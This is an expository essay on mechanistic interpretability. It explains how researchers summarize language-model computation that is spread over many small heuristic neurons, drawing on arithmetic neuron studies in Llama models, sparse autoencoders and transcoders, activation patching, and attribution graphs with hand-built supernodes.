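# Summarizing neural network computation that is spread over many partial heuristics

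## What a bundle of heuristics is and why it needs summarizing

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. Explaining the outputs is easiest when the network carries out a single algorithm that a person could write down. In large language models, researchers often find hundreds of small rules instead, called heuristics. Each heuristic responds to a pattern in the input and makes the answers that fit it more likely, but no single heuristic determines the answer. Nobody can hold several hundred of them in mind at once, so summarizing them means sorting them into a few groups and describing each group.

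When Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, completes "226 − 68 =", one unit is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes this unit and many others like it. This unit cannot pick out 158 by itself, but 158 gets the highest score because many units each raise its score a little.

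### How a transformer adds up an answer

Llama3-8B is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It cuts text into tokens (words, fragments of words or, for whole numbers up to 1,000, entire numbers) and turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave in place what was already there:

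$$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the vector after layer $i$, $a_i$ is the output of the attention block and $m_i$ is the output of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

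The MLP's output is a sum too. Its hidden layer consists of neurons, and each neuron $n$ has an activation $h_n$, which depends on the input, and a vector $v_n$, which stays fixed after training:

$$m = \sum_n h_n v_n$$

So a neuron affects the rest of the network only by adding its written vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model above, has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, about 459,000 in all. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (Elhage et al.), so the written vectors cannot all be linearly independent.

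After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score per token, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step, the direct path from a neuron's output to the logits consists only of addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. The logit of "158" is therefore a sum in which each neuron's direct contribution is a separate term, and a neuron nudges the answer by making that term larger or smaller.

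The same matrix can also multiply a vector from the middle of the network, or the vector that a single neuron writes. This method, called the logit lens, gives a list of the tokens the vector promotes. For the neuron in the subtraction example, the list contains numbers from 150 to 180. A neuron's list is uninformative when the neuron writes something that only a later layer uses. The logit lens can also fail on intermediate states of the stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it yields no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and proposes a trained correction for each layer.

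### From neurons to features

Many neurons stand for more than one thing, which makes them inconvenient units for an explanation. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites a test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the neurons.

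The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it can assign each concept a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron. Each direction is a particular combination of many neurons' activations. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions can overlap slightly, and this overlap does little harm when only a few concepts are active at a time. As a result, each neuron helps represent many concepts.

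If this is right, a better set of units should be recoverable from the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes one way to look for it. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer vector of feature activations,

$$f = g(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}),$$

where $g$ is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes having many features active at once, which pushes each feature towards one recognizable pattern.

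An autoencoder of this kind describes the state of the network at one place. A transcoder imitates a computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input, with sparse features in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A pattern that several successive layers reinforce can then appear as one feature instead of several. "Sparse dictionary" is the common name for all of these.

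The substitution is inexact. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases, on a test set from which they had removed the easy predictions. Some researchers also doubt that the substitution is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that on a test of subject–verb agreement, a set of raw neurons could be as small and as complete as a set of autoencoder features. This required measuring the neurons' activations inside the MLP and scoring their importance with a better method than earlier work had used. Researchers still use both neurons and features, and "unit" below refers to either.

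### Removing units and swapping their activations

A unit can be active on a prompt without affecting the output, so researchers intervene on the model to test whether the unit matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes one such intervention, activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with its stored value, and checks how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. The two prompts differ in little besides the landmark, so a large change means that the replaced activation carried information about the landmark.

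Ablation is a cruder operation that removes a unit's contribution in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning for the network and may never occur in practice. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the activation from a run on another input, so it is a form of patching, and it tends to keep the network closer to states it normally reaches.

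A circuit is a subset of a model's units, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task. Its faithfulness score is the share of the full model's performance that survives when an experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, usually by mean ablation:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance (for example, by the logit of the correct answer), $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated.

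Bundles of heuristics are hard to study with these tools because the heuristics can substitute for one another. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They removed nearly all other MLP neurons from the six layers involved, then removed the six in every possible combination. They measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With all six neurons present, it was 0.06. With any one missing, it stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, so an experimenter who ablated the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. With all six missing, it rose to 4.56.

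### One clean algorithm, or hundreds of nudges

Addition modulo 12 is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks trained only on such sums, with a larger modulus, learn a compact solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how they place each number on a circle, so that adding becomes rotating, and how each neuron responds to a single frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits Nanda and colleagues with fully reverse-engineering one such network in 2023, and Zhong and colleagues with discovering that same year that a different algorithm can also solve the task. A person can write either solution in a few lines of trigonometry. One formula, with a few numbers filled in for each neuron, covers all the neurons, so they don't need to be summarized.

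A pretrained language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and Nikankin and colleagues found no comparable formula in Llama3-8B. They found that keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, was enough for high faithfulness on arithmetic prompts. That is still a very long list, because the relevant layers are the upper half of the network, which makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. Roughly 45% of the neurons that are important for one operation are important for that operation only.

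### How much there is to summarize

Arithmetic might be an unusual case. Two studies by one group tried to measure how much of a language model takes part in an ordinary prediction, and they reached opposite conclusions within a few months. Both treat the model as a graph whose edges are the vectors that attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream pass along, and test how small a subgraph can be while still reproducing the model's output probabilities. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) kept every edge whose vector exceeded a fixed size. Across 13 models, the error fell gradually as the subgraph grew, with no sharp drop to suggest a small core, and they concluded that the computation is generally dense.

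They then changed the search in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), scoring each edge relative to the others entering the same node and adding the strongest available edge first. Across ten models, about 0.1% of the edges were now enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% recovered 40 to 60% of the probability mass. Each further improvement was small and needed many more edges. Neither search is exhaustive, so each gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient subgraph. The later, smaller figures are therefore the better guide.

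A core that makes up a small percentage of a model's edges can still contain thousands of them. For a 100-token input, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about five million edges, so a core of 0.1% contains about 5,000. Each MLP counts as a single edge at each token position, however many of its neurons are active.

Narrower questions take fewer neurons to answer, but Arora and colleagues still needed about 200 to explain just the choice between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Explanations that use features are also too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues draw the influences among the features active on one prompt as an attribution graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after they discard the weak connections.

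So far, small groups of neurons that recur from prompt to prompt, like the six behind "an", have been found to explain model behaviour on only a minority of prompts. Shilov and colleagues searched for such groups using ten million prompts and allowed up to 128 neurons in each group. On 10.3% of new prompts, they found a group that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, against 3% for a random baseline. On 3.3%, they found a group that accounted for twelve layers or more. They stress that their search can miss groups, and it examines only the last token position. For about nine prompts in ten, we do not yet have a short list of neurons that would explain even a single layer's contribution to a reader.

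### The parts of a summary

A summary of a bundle has three parts: a rule that assigns units to groups, a label for each group, and a claim about how the groups affect each other and the output. For "226 − 68 =", the rule could put neurons that respond to the approximate size of the result in one group and neurons that respond to its last digit in another. The labels would be "size" and "last digit". The claim would be that the two groups add their boosts independently, and that the model answers 158 because it is the only number both groups boost. Each part can fail without the others. The rule may group neurons that do different jobs, a label may fit only the examples someone inspected, and the groups may interact in ways the claim leaves out.

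Published work does not always supply all three. Shilov and colleagues group neurons that are repeatedly important on the same prompts and use a language model to describe and classify many of the groups, but they do not say how one group affects another. Ameisen and colleagues form groups called supernodes in attribution graphs, and the arrows between supernodes are claims about how one affects another.

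Labeling a group of neurons as a unit hides how much the behaviour depends on each one. The label "promotes words beginning with a vowel after *an*" covers six neurons. One of them, in layer 14, restores most of the behaviour by itself, yet two of the others can nearly make up for its absence. Shilov and colleagues also describe a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text. Its label is equally simple, but removing a single neuron raises the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A reader who has only the labels cannot tell the redundant group from the fragile one, and would make wrong predictions about what happens when a neuron fails or is edited.

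The explanation may also depend on how the neurons are grouped. Shilov and colleagues ran their grouping procedure at six settings, from coarse to fine, and obtained six different divisions of the same neurons. No single setting explained more than 5.7% of prompts, so the 10.3% figure depends on pooling groups from divisions with different boundaries. The contrast is sharper in arithmetic, where Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of neurons with assorted rules. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, isolated 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that take part in adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They sorted these neurons by the period of each one's repeating pattern, such as 2, 5 or 10, and described the result as a base-10 addition mechanism. The models and tasks differ somewhat, so both accounts may be true. They may also be competing descriptions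 of one mechanism, and a high faithfulness score for either would not settle which of these is the case.

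## Sorting neurons by the number patterns they respond to

One way to summarize a set of neurons is to define a few types of rule and check which type each neuron fits. Nikankin and colleagues did this for the 3,200 neurons that matter most for each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B, and matched 91% of them to types such as "active when the result lies in a certain range". They then removed neurons by type to test whether the labels predict which calculations the model gets wrong. They also found similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

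### Choosing the neurons

Every prompt has four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. The model has to produce the whole answer as the next token. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to know how the model gets calculations right, so they searched for important components using only prompts that it completes correctly.

To measure how much a component matters, they patched its activation on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" with the one from an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and compared the output probabilities. If $r$ is the answer to the first prompt (158) and $r'$ the answer to the second (38), the effect is

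$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q(r')}{p(r')} + \frac{p(r)}{q(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $p$ is an answer's probability before the patch and $q$ its probability afterwards. The first ratio grows when the patch makes 38 more likely, and the second grows when it makes 158 less likely. The measure comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023). Because it uses ratios, a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts as a large effect even though the model's answer stays the same. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the measurement with logits, which largely avoids this problem, and the same components came out on top.

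Nikankin and colleagues began with whole attention heads and MLPs. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs twenty. Three of these heads serve all four operations, and each copies either the first number, the operator or the second number to the position of the equals sign. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream at that position can identify the correct answer. The MLPs in the upper half of the network must therefore be mainly responsible for producing it. They patched every neuron in those 16 layers separately and kept the 200 with the largest average effect in each layer.

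### Reading a neuron from both ends

An operand plot is a heat map of a neuron's activation at the equals sign, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Both axes here run from 0 to 300. Each operation needs its own plot.

Different rules produce different shapes. A neuron that responds to the size of one operand produces a band parallel to an axis. One that responds to the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, because all pairs with the same sum lie on one diagonal. One that responds to the difference produces a diagonal band that runs the other way. A neuron that responds to remainders produces evenly spaced stripes.

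The plot gives the inputs that activate a neuron but not the neuron's effect. For the effect, Nikankin and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector the neuron writes and listed the numbers it promotes most. They found two kinds of neuron:

- A **direct heuristic** depends on both operands and promotes the answers to the calculations that activate it. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 is active for additions with results in the 250s, and the ten numbers it promotes most are exactly 250 to 259.
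- An **indirect heuristic** depends on one operand, and its vector often encodes something for later layers to use. Neuron 360 in layer 16 is active for subtractions whose second number ends in 8. The numbers it promotes most include 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection with that rule.

The label of an indirect heuristic describes the number pattern a neuron responds to, but doesn't explain what the neuron contributes to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues did not trace which later neurons use the neuron's output, although other researchers have since traced such pathways for the sum 36 + 59.

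### Measuring the overlap with a rule

The labelling itself is automatic. Let $A_{ij}$ be the neuron's activation when the operands are $i$ and $j$, and let $\ell(x)$ be the logit-lens score that its written vector gives to the number $x$. For a direct heuristic, the procedure multiplies the two patterns point by point:

$$C_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\ell(i \circ j)$$

Here $i \circ j$ is the correct answer, so $C_{ij}$ estimates how much the neuron directly adds to that answer's logit. We have no reason to expect an indirect heuristic to promote the correct answer, so in that case $C_{ij}$ is just $A_{ij}$.

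The next step takes a candidate rule $H$ and collects the set $P_H$ of all prompts that satisfy it. If there are $k$ of them, the procedure also collects $T_k$, the $k$ prompts with the highest values of $C$. The score is the share that the two sets have in common:

$$s = \frac{|P_H \cap T_k|}{k}$$

A neuron gets the label if $s$ is at least 0.6. At exactly 0.6, 40% of the neuron's strongest prompts violate the rule, and 40% of the prompts that satisfy the rule are not among the neuron's strongest prompts. No independent record of the correct labels exists, so Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand.

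The candidate rules belong to five types, which they drew up after looking at many plots.

| Type | What the rule requires | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval of fixed width (10, 30, 50 or 100, except in division) | Subtraction: result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder after division by a given number | Subtraction: result divisible by 8 |
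| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Subtraction: second operand ends in 8 |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Subtraction: promotes 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Division: result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The same threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. An unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on the rule that the first operand is even, because half of all prompts satisfy it, but only about 0.01 on a rule that covers 1% of prompts. Trying many candidate rules also makes it easier for one of them to reach 0.6 on a neuron whose real pattern is different, and the remainder type alone allows 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number it applies to. The 91% figure therefore needs support from tests that intervene on the model.

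### How small boosts settle on 158

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 responds to results between 150 and 180. The prompt "226 − 68 =" satisfies this rule and many others, such as "the first operand is even".

A made-up calculation helps to explain how weak boosts can produce a confident answer. Take four rules about the result that 158 satisfies. Suppose ten neurons implement each rule, and each neuron adds 0.3 to the logit of every number that fits. (In the real model the boosts are unequal.)

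| Number | From 150 to 180 | Even | Tens digit 5 | Last digit 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 168 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 258 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 157 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

No other number gets more than 9. The softmax turns a lead of 3 into a ratio of $e^3$, so the model assigns 158 about 20 times the probability of any other number. A single neuron changes such a ratio by a factor of only $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35.

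Removing all neurons of one type can do a lot of damage or none. Without the tens-digit neurons, 158 ties with 168. Without the even-number neurons, 158 still leads by 3, because every number that ends in 8 is even.

### Removing neurons by type and by prompt

Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule by setting the activations of all its neurons to zero and running the model on 100 prompts that satisfy the rule and 100 that do not. On the prompts that satisfy the rule, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. It generally fell less on the others. They say accuracy did not fall further because neurons often fail to respond to some of the prompts their rule covers, and because other rules still boost the right answer.

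In the second experiment, they listed the rules that a prompt's operands and correct result satisfy, then removed the neurons with the highest scores for those rules. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules the prompt does not satisfy. Removing the high-scoring neurons reduced accuracy far more in every model. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

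This is better evidence for the labels than the 91% figure, since the experimenters could use the labels alone to pick out neurons that matter for a prompt. But part of the gap is unsurprising, because a neuron whose rule does not apply is usually close to inactive, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes very little. The experiment supports the claim that the labels predict when neurons are active and that these neurons matter together, though a label could still leave out much of what its neuron contributes.

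The labels are less useful for explaining mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. The prompts it gets wrong had more matching neurons on average, although the researchers had thought that a shortage of them might cause the errors. Counting the rules that apply to a prompt therefore would not predict whether the model will get it right. The matching neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower for the prompts the model gets wrong. This is at best a partial explanation, because a model answers wrongly when a rival answer gets a higher logit, and the total leaves out whatever the same neurons add to rival answers.

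They also looked at how the heuristics develop, using saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The neurons acquired their final labels gradually. At each checkpoint, those that already had their final label accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Targeted removal damaged performance at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced some earlier mechanism. However, the heuristics may develop differently in a stronger model, since even at the end of training Pythia-6.9B solves only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions, against 97% and 96% for Llama3-8B.

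### Where the labels stop fitting

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types by hand and may have imposed human categories on the model. Some neurons fit these categories only roughly. For addition, neuron 2919 in layer 31 has the labels "tens digit 6" and "ends in 64". The ten numbers it promotes most all end in 63 or 64, a simple rule that neither label expresses. Interval labels can also be inexact because the procedure tries only some starting points, so a neuron that responds to operands from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

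One neuron can also have several labels, which may all describe the same function. Neuron 9208, which promotes 250 to 259, counts as a range neuron for 240 to 270, a range neuron for 250 to 300 and a digit-pattern neuron for a 5 in the tens place. In multiplication, neuron 9988 in layer 30 has three labels: first operand divisible by 13, second operand divisible by 13, and result divisible by 13. Because 13 is prime, the result is divisible by 13 exactly when at least one operand is, so the third label covers the same cases as the first two combined. A tally of neurons by type would count this neuron more than once.

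The remaining 9%, nearly 300 neurons per operation, match none of the rules. Nikankin and colleagues inspected some of them by hand and found no clear pattern, although these neurons affect the answer as much as many of the labelled ones. They suggest that these neurons may also belong to the bag of heuristics, responding to patterns not yet identified.

The number of neurons that get a label depends heavily on which rules are available. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, selected the 320 neurons in Llama3-8B with the largest effect on addition. Setting them all to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons did not reduce accuracy. When they then applied the overlap method using only rules about a single digit of the result, it labelled 66 of the 320 neurons, or about 20%.

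That does not contradict the 91%, because Du and colleagues left out ranges, remainders and all rules about operands. But they also found that the overlap method missed information in the neurons, since a linear classifier could predict each digit of the result from the 320 activations with over 90% accuracy. The overlap method uses only the prompts where a neuron is most active, whereas a classifier can also use a neuron that takes a distinctive middling value for a certain digit, and can combine many individually unreliable neurons.

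They used the classifier's weights to rank neurons for each digit and then tried to change the model's answer. To turn a final 6 into a final 7, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on results ending in 7. These changes produced the intended last digit in 81.4% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1%. They produced the intended hundreds digit in 39.0% of cases, even with 100 neurons. These experiments are more demanding than ablation because they have to produce a specific wrong answer, not just any failure.

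Sorting by rules is practical in arithmetic because a researcher can list every input and check mechanically whether it satisfies a rule. The same is true of board games. In 2024, researchers studying Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the game Othello, found many independent rules tied to particular squares. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Researchers can't list the inputs this way for ordinary text. They can also start from the task instead of the neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines its candidate rules without looking at neurons, and allows that a model may use heuristics alongside an exact calculation.

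### The same sums in words and in code

A label such as "result from 150 to 180" would be more useful if it also held when the question is not written in symbols. There was early evidence that some of the machinery is shared. In GPT-J, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* compared the 400 most important units for arithmetic in numerals with those for arithmetic in number words, and half were the same. Chance would give about 10%. (The units there were dimensions of an MLP's output, not hidden neurons.)

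Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and selected neurons separately for each form. Exact patching of every neuron is slow, so they first estimated each effect from a gradient:

$$E \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

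Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ is its activation on the other prompt, and $m$ is the effect measure. They then used exact patching on the best 2,000 candidates in each layer and kept 200.

The three lists overlapped most when Naganna and colleagues compared only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Longer lists overlapped less, either because the lower-ranked neurons are specific to one form or because their ranks are noisier. With attention heads and early layers left intact, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to bring addition and subtraction close to full performance in all three forms. Multiplication and division needed more neurons.

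Naganna and colleagues studied calculations that the model gets right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and the repair rate for multiplication was 80 to 85%. Copying random neurons instead repaired almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same neurons, and that the model does not use a separate circuit for each form.

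That conclusion is uncertain because copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run is close to pasting in the answer. That run had already computed the answer, and many of these neurons respond to the result. The experiment does show that the later layers can use these neurons' output in the same way whatever the form of the question, but it does not locate the fault in the failed run, which could lie in the attention heads that should have delivered the operands.

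The neurons were also more consistent across the three forms than their labels were. Naganna and colleagues ran the overlap method on the shared neurons in each form and grouped the resulting rules into families, such as "result range" or "operand digit pattern". On average, only 30.6% of the labelled neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same families in all three forms. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. A more lenient measure, the number of families that two forms share divided by the number found in either, averaged 0.75. For multiplication it was 0.76, though randomly shuffled labels gave 0.57.

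Many shared neurons had no label to compare, because the method labelled only 594 of 784 neurons for addition and 424 of 768 for division. Naganna and colleagues call arithmetic "largely form-invariant at the neuron level", which seems fair as a description of which neurons are used. But a label derived from symbolic prompts less reliably describes what the same neuron does in a word problem. Models may reuse arithmetic neurons well beyond word problems, since the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues sorted by period are also used for sums about months and weekdays.

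### Sorting by digit position

Many of the rules concern a single digit, so the neurons might be better grouped by digit position than by type. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) divided neurons into groups for units, tens and hundreds. They used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, all without carries, and classed prompts together when they required the same calculation at a given position. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all require 7 + 1 in the units.

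They computed a Fisher score for each neuron and position, which is high when activations differ a lot between these classes and little within them. They assigned a neuron to the group for a position if its score there exceeded a threshold.

To test the groups, they copied one group's activations from one addition prompt into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, copying its activations from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, with the best threshold for each group, the model switched to the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

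The separation was good but incomplete. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the units group in the 8B model, the probability of the intended answer rose by 31 percentage points on average, but the probability of an answer in which the tens digit also changed rose by 11 points.

A further test used calculations with a carry. The units group was copied from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. The possible answers were 572, with only the last digit changed, and 582, with the carry also added to the tens. In tests of this kind, the answer without the carry gained the most probability. The units group therefore seems to hold the digit, while some other part of the network handles most of the carry. An account with only three independent digit groups would predict wrong answers to many ordinary additions.

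These groups are also large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups for addition, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed for high faithfulness. The Fisher score selects neurons that carry information about a digit, whether or not the answer depends on them. Replacing so many activations at once can show that information about the digits is separable, but it cannot identify which neurons are responsible.

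Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may partly be fragments of digit circuits. For example, a neuron that responds to results with remainder 4 after division by 5 responds to results ending in 4 or 9, so it could belong to the units group. They inspected the 20 highest-scoring neurons per group in each layer and found cases that fit, including a neuron for even results in the units group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group.

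They describe this check as preliminary, and it covers the neurons most likely to fit. Other heuristics depend on more than one digit. Whether a number lies between 150 and 180 depends on its hundreds and tens digits, and whether it is divisible by 8 can depend on all three. The results of Du and colleagues suggest why the same model can provide evidence for both descriptions. Only a fifth of their 320 neurons individually matched a digit rule, but a classifier could read every digit from the activity of all 320.

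## Grouping features into supernodes by hand

Researchers can't list every possible input for ordinary text as they can for arithmetic, so Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt at a time. They trace which features contribute to the answer, draw the result as an attribution graph, and group features that have the same role on that prompt into supernodes. They choose each supernode's members and label by hand.

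One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the acronym.

### How to build an attribution graph

Each edge of the graph has to express the effect of one feature on another as a single number. The original model has no such numbers, because MLPs, attention and normalization are nonlinear and the effect of a feature depends on what else is active. Ameisen and colleagues get around this by building a simplified copy of the model for each prompt:

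1. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, so that features take the place of neurons.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record two things: its attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and the factors by which normalization rescales the residual stream. The copy uses these values as constants.
3. They measure the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation of it, and add this gap back as another constant.

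On this prompt, the copy produces exactly the same output as the original. Step 3 guarantees this no matter how poor the imitation is, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

The graph's nodes are the prompt tokens, the features active at each token position, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the gaps from step 3. Error nodes have no interpretation and no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there.

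The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source. $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes to layer $\ell$, and the sum runs over all layers from the source's layer $\ell_s$ to the last one before the target's layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J$ describes how the copy carries a vector from the source's token position $c_s$ to the target's, $c_t$, adding up every route through the residual stream and the attention heads. $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target responds to. The edge weight therefore measures how much of what the source writes reaches the target and points in that direction. If a source feature has an activation of 4 and each unit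 adds 0.5 to the target's input, the weight is 2. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input, which activates the feature if it exceeds a threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the matrix of rescaled weights, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

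$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, and then the most important edges between them. A feature that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it, because influence is calculated from absolute values.

To check these influence scores, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how later features changed. The scores predicted the size of the changes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

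### Why single features are too specific

Three features in the acronym graph are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalization. On this prompt only the first letter matters, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Showing them separately would make the graph harder to read without explaining more about the answer.

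The same problem affects features that promote a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, completes with "during". Each feature they found for saying "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Researchers call this feature splitting. A smaller transcoder might have broader features, but it would capture less of the model's computation. Grouping narrow features by hand is a way to work around the splitting without using a smaller transcoder.

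The cross-layer transcoder already does some grouping. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues also built a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer. That graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

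### Which features belong together

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges in the graph. They also generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes with the same sign. The sign matters because an arrow between two supernodes combines the edges of their members, and edges with opposite signs would cancel.

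The kind of similarity that matters depends on the claim the researcher wants to make about the mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives an example from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One of the Texas features it identifies responds to text about law and government in Texas. Law is irrelevant to this prompt but could be the important part of the feature's meaning on another, so the same feature could belong to a "Texas" group in one graph and a "law" group in the next.

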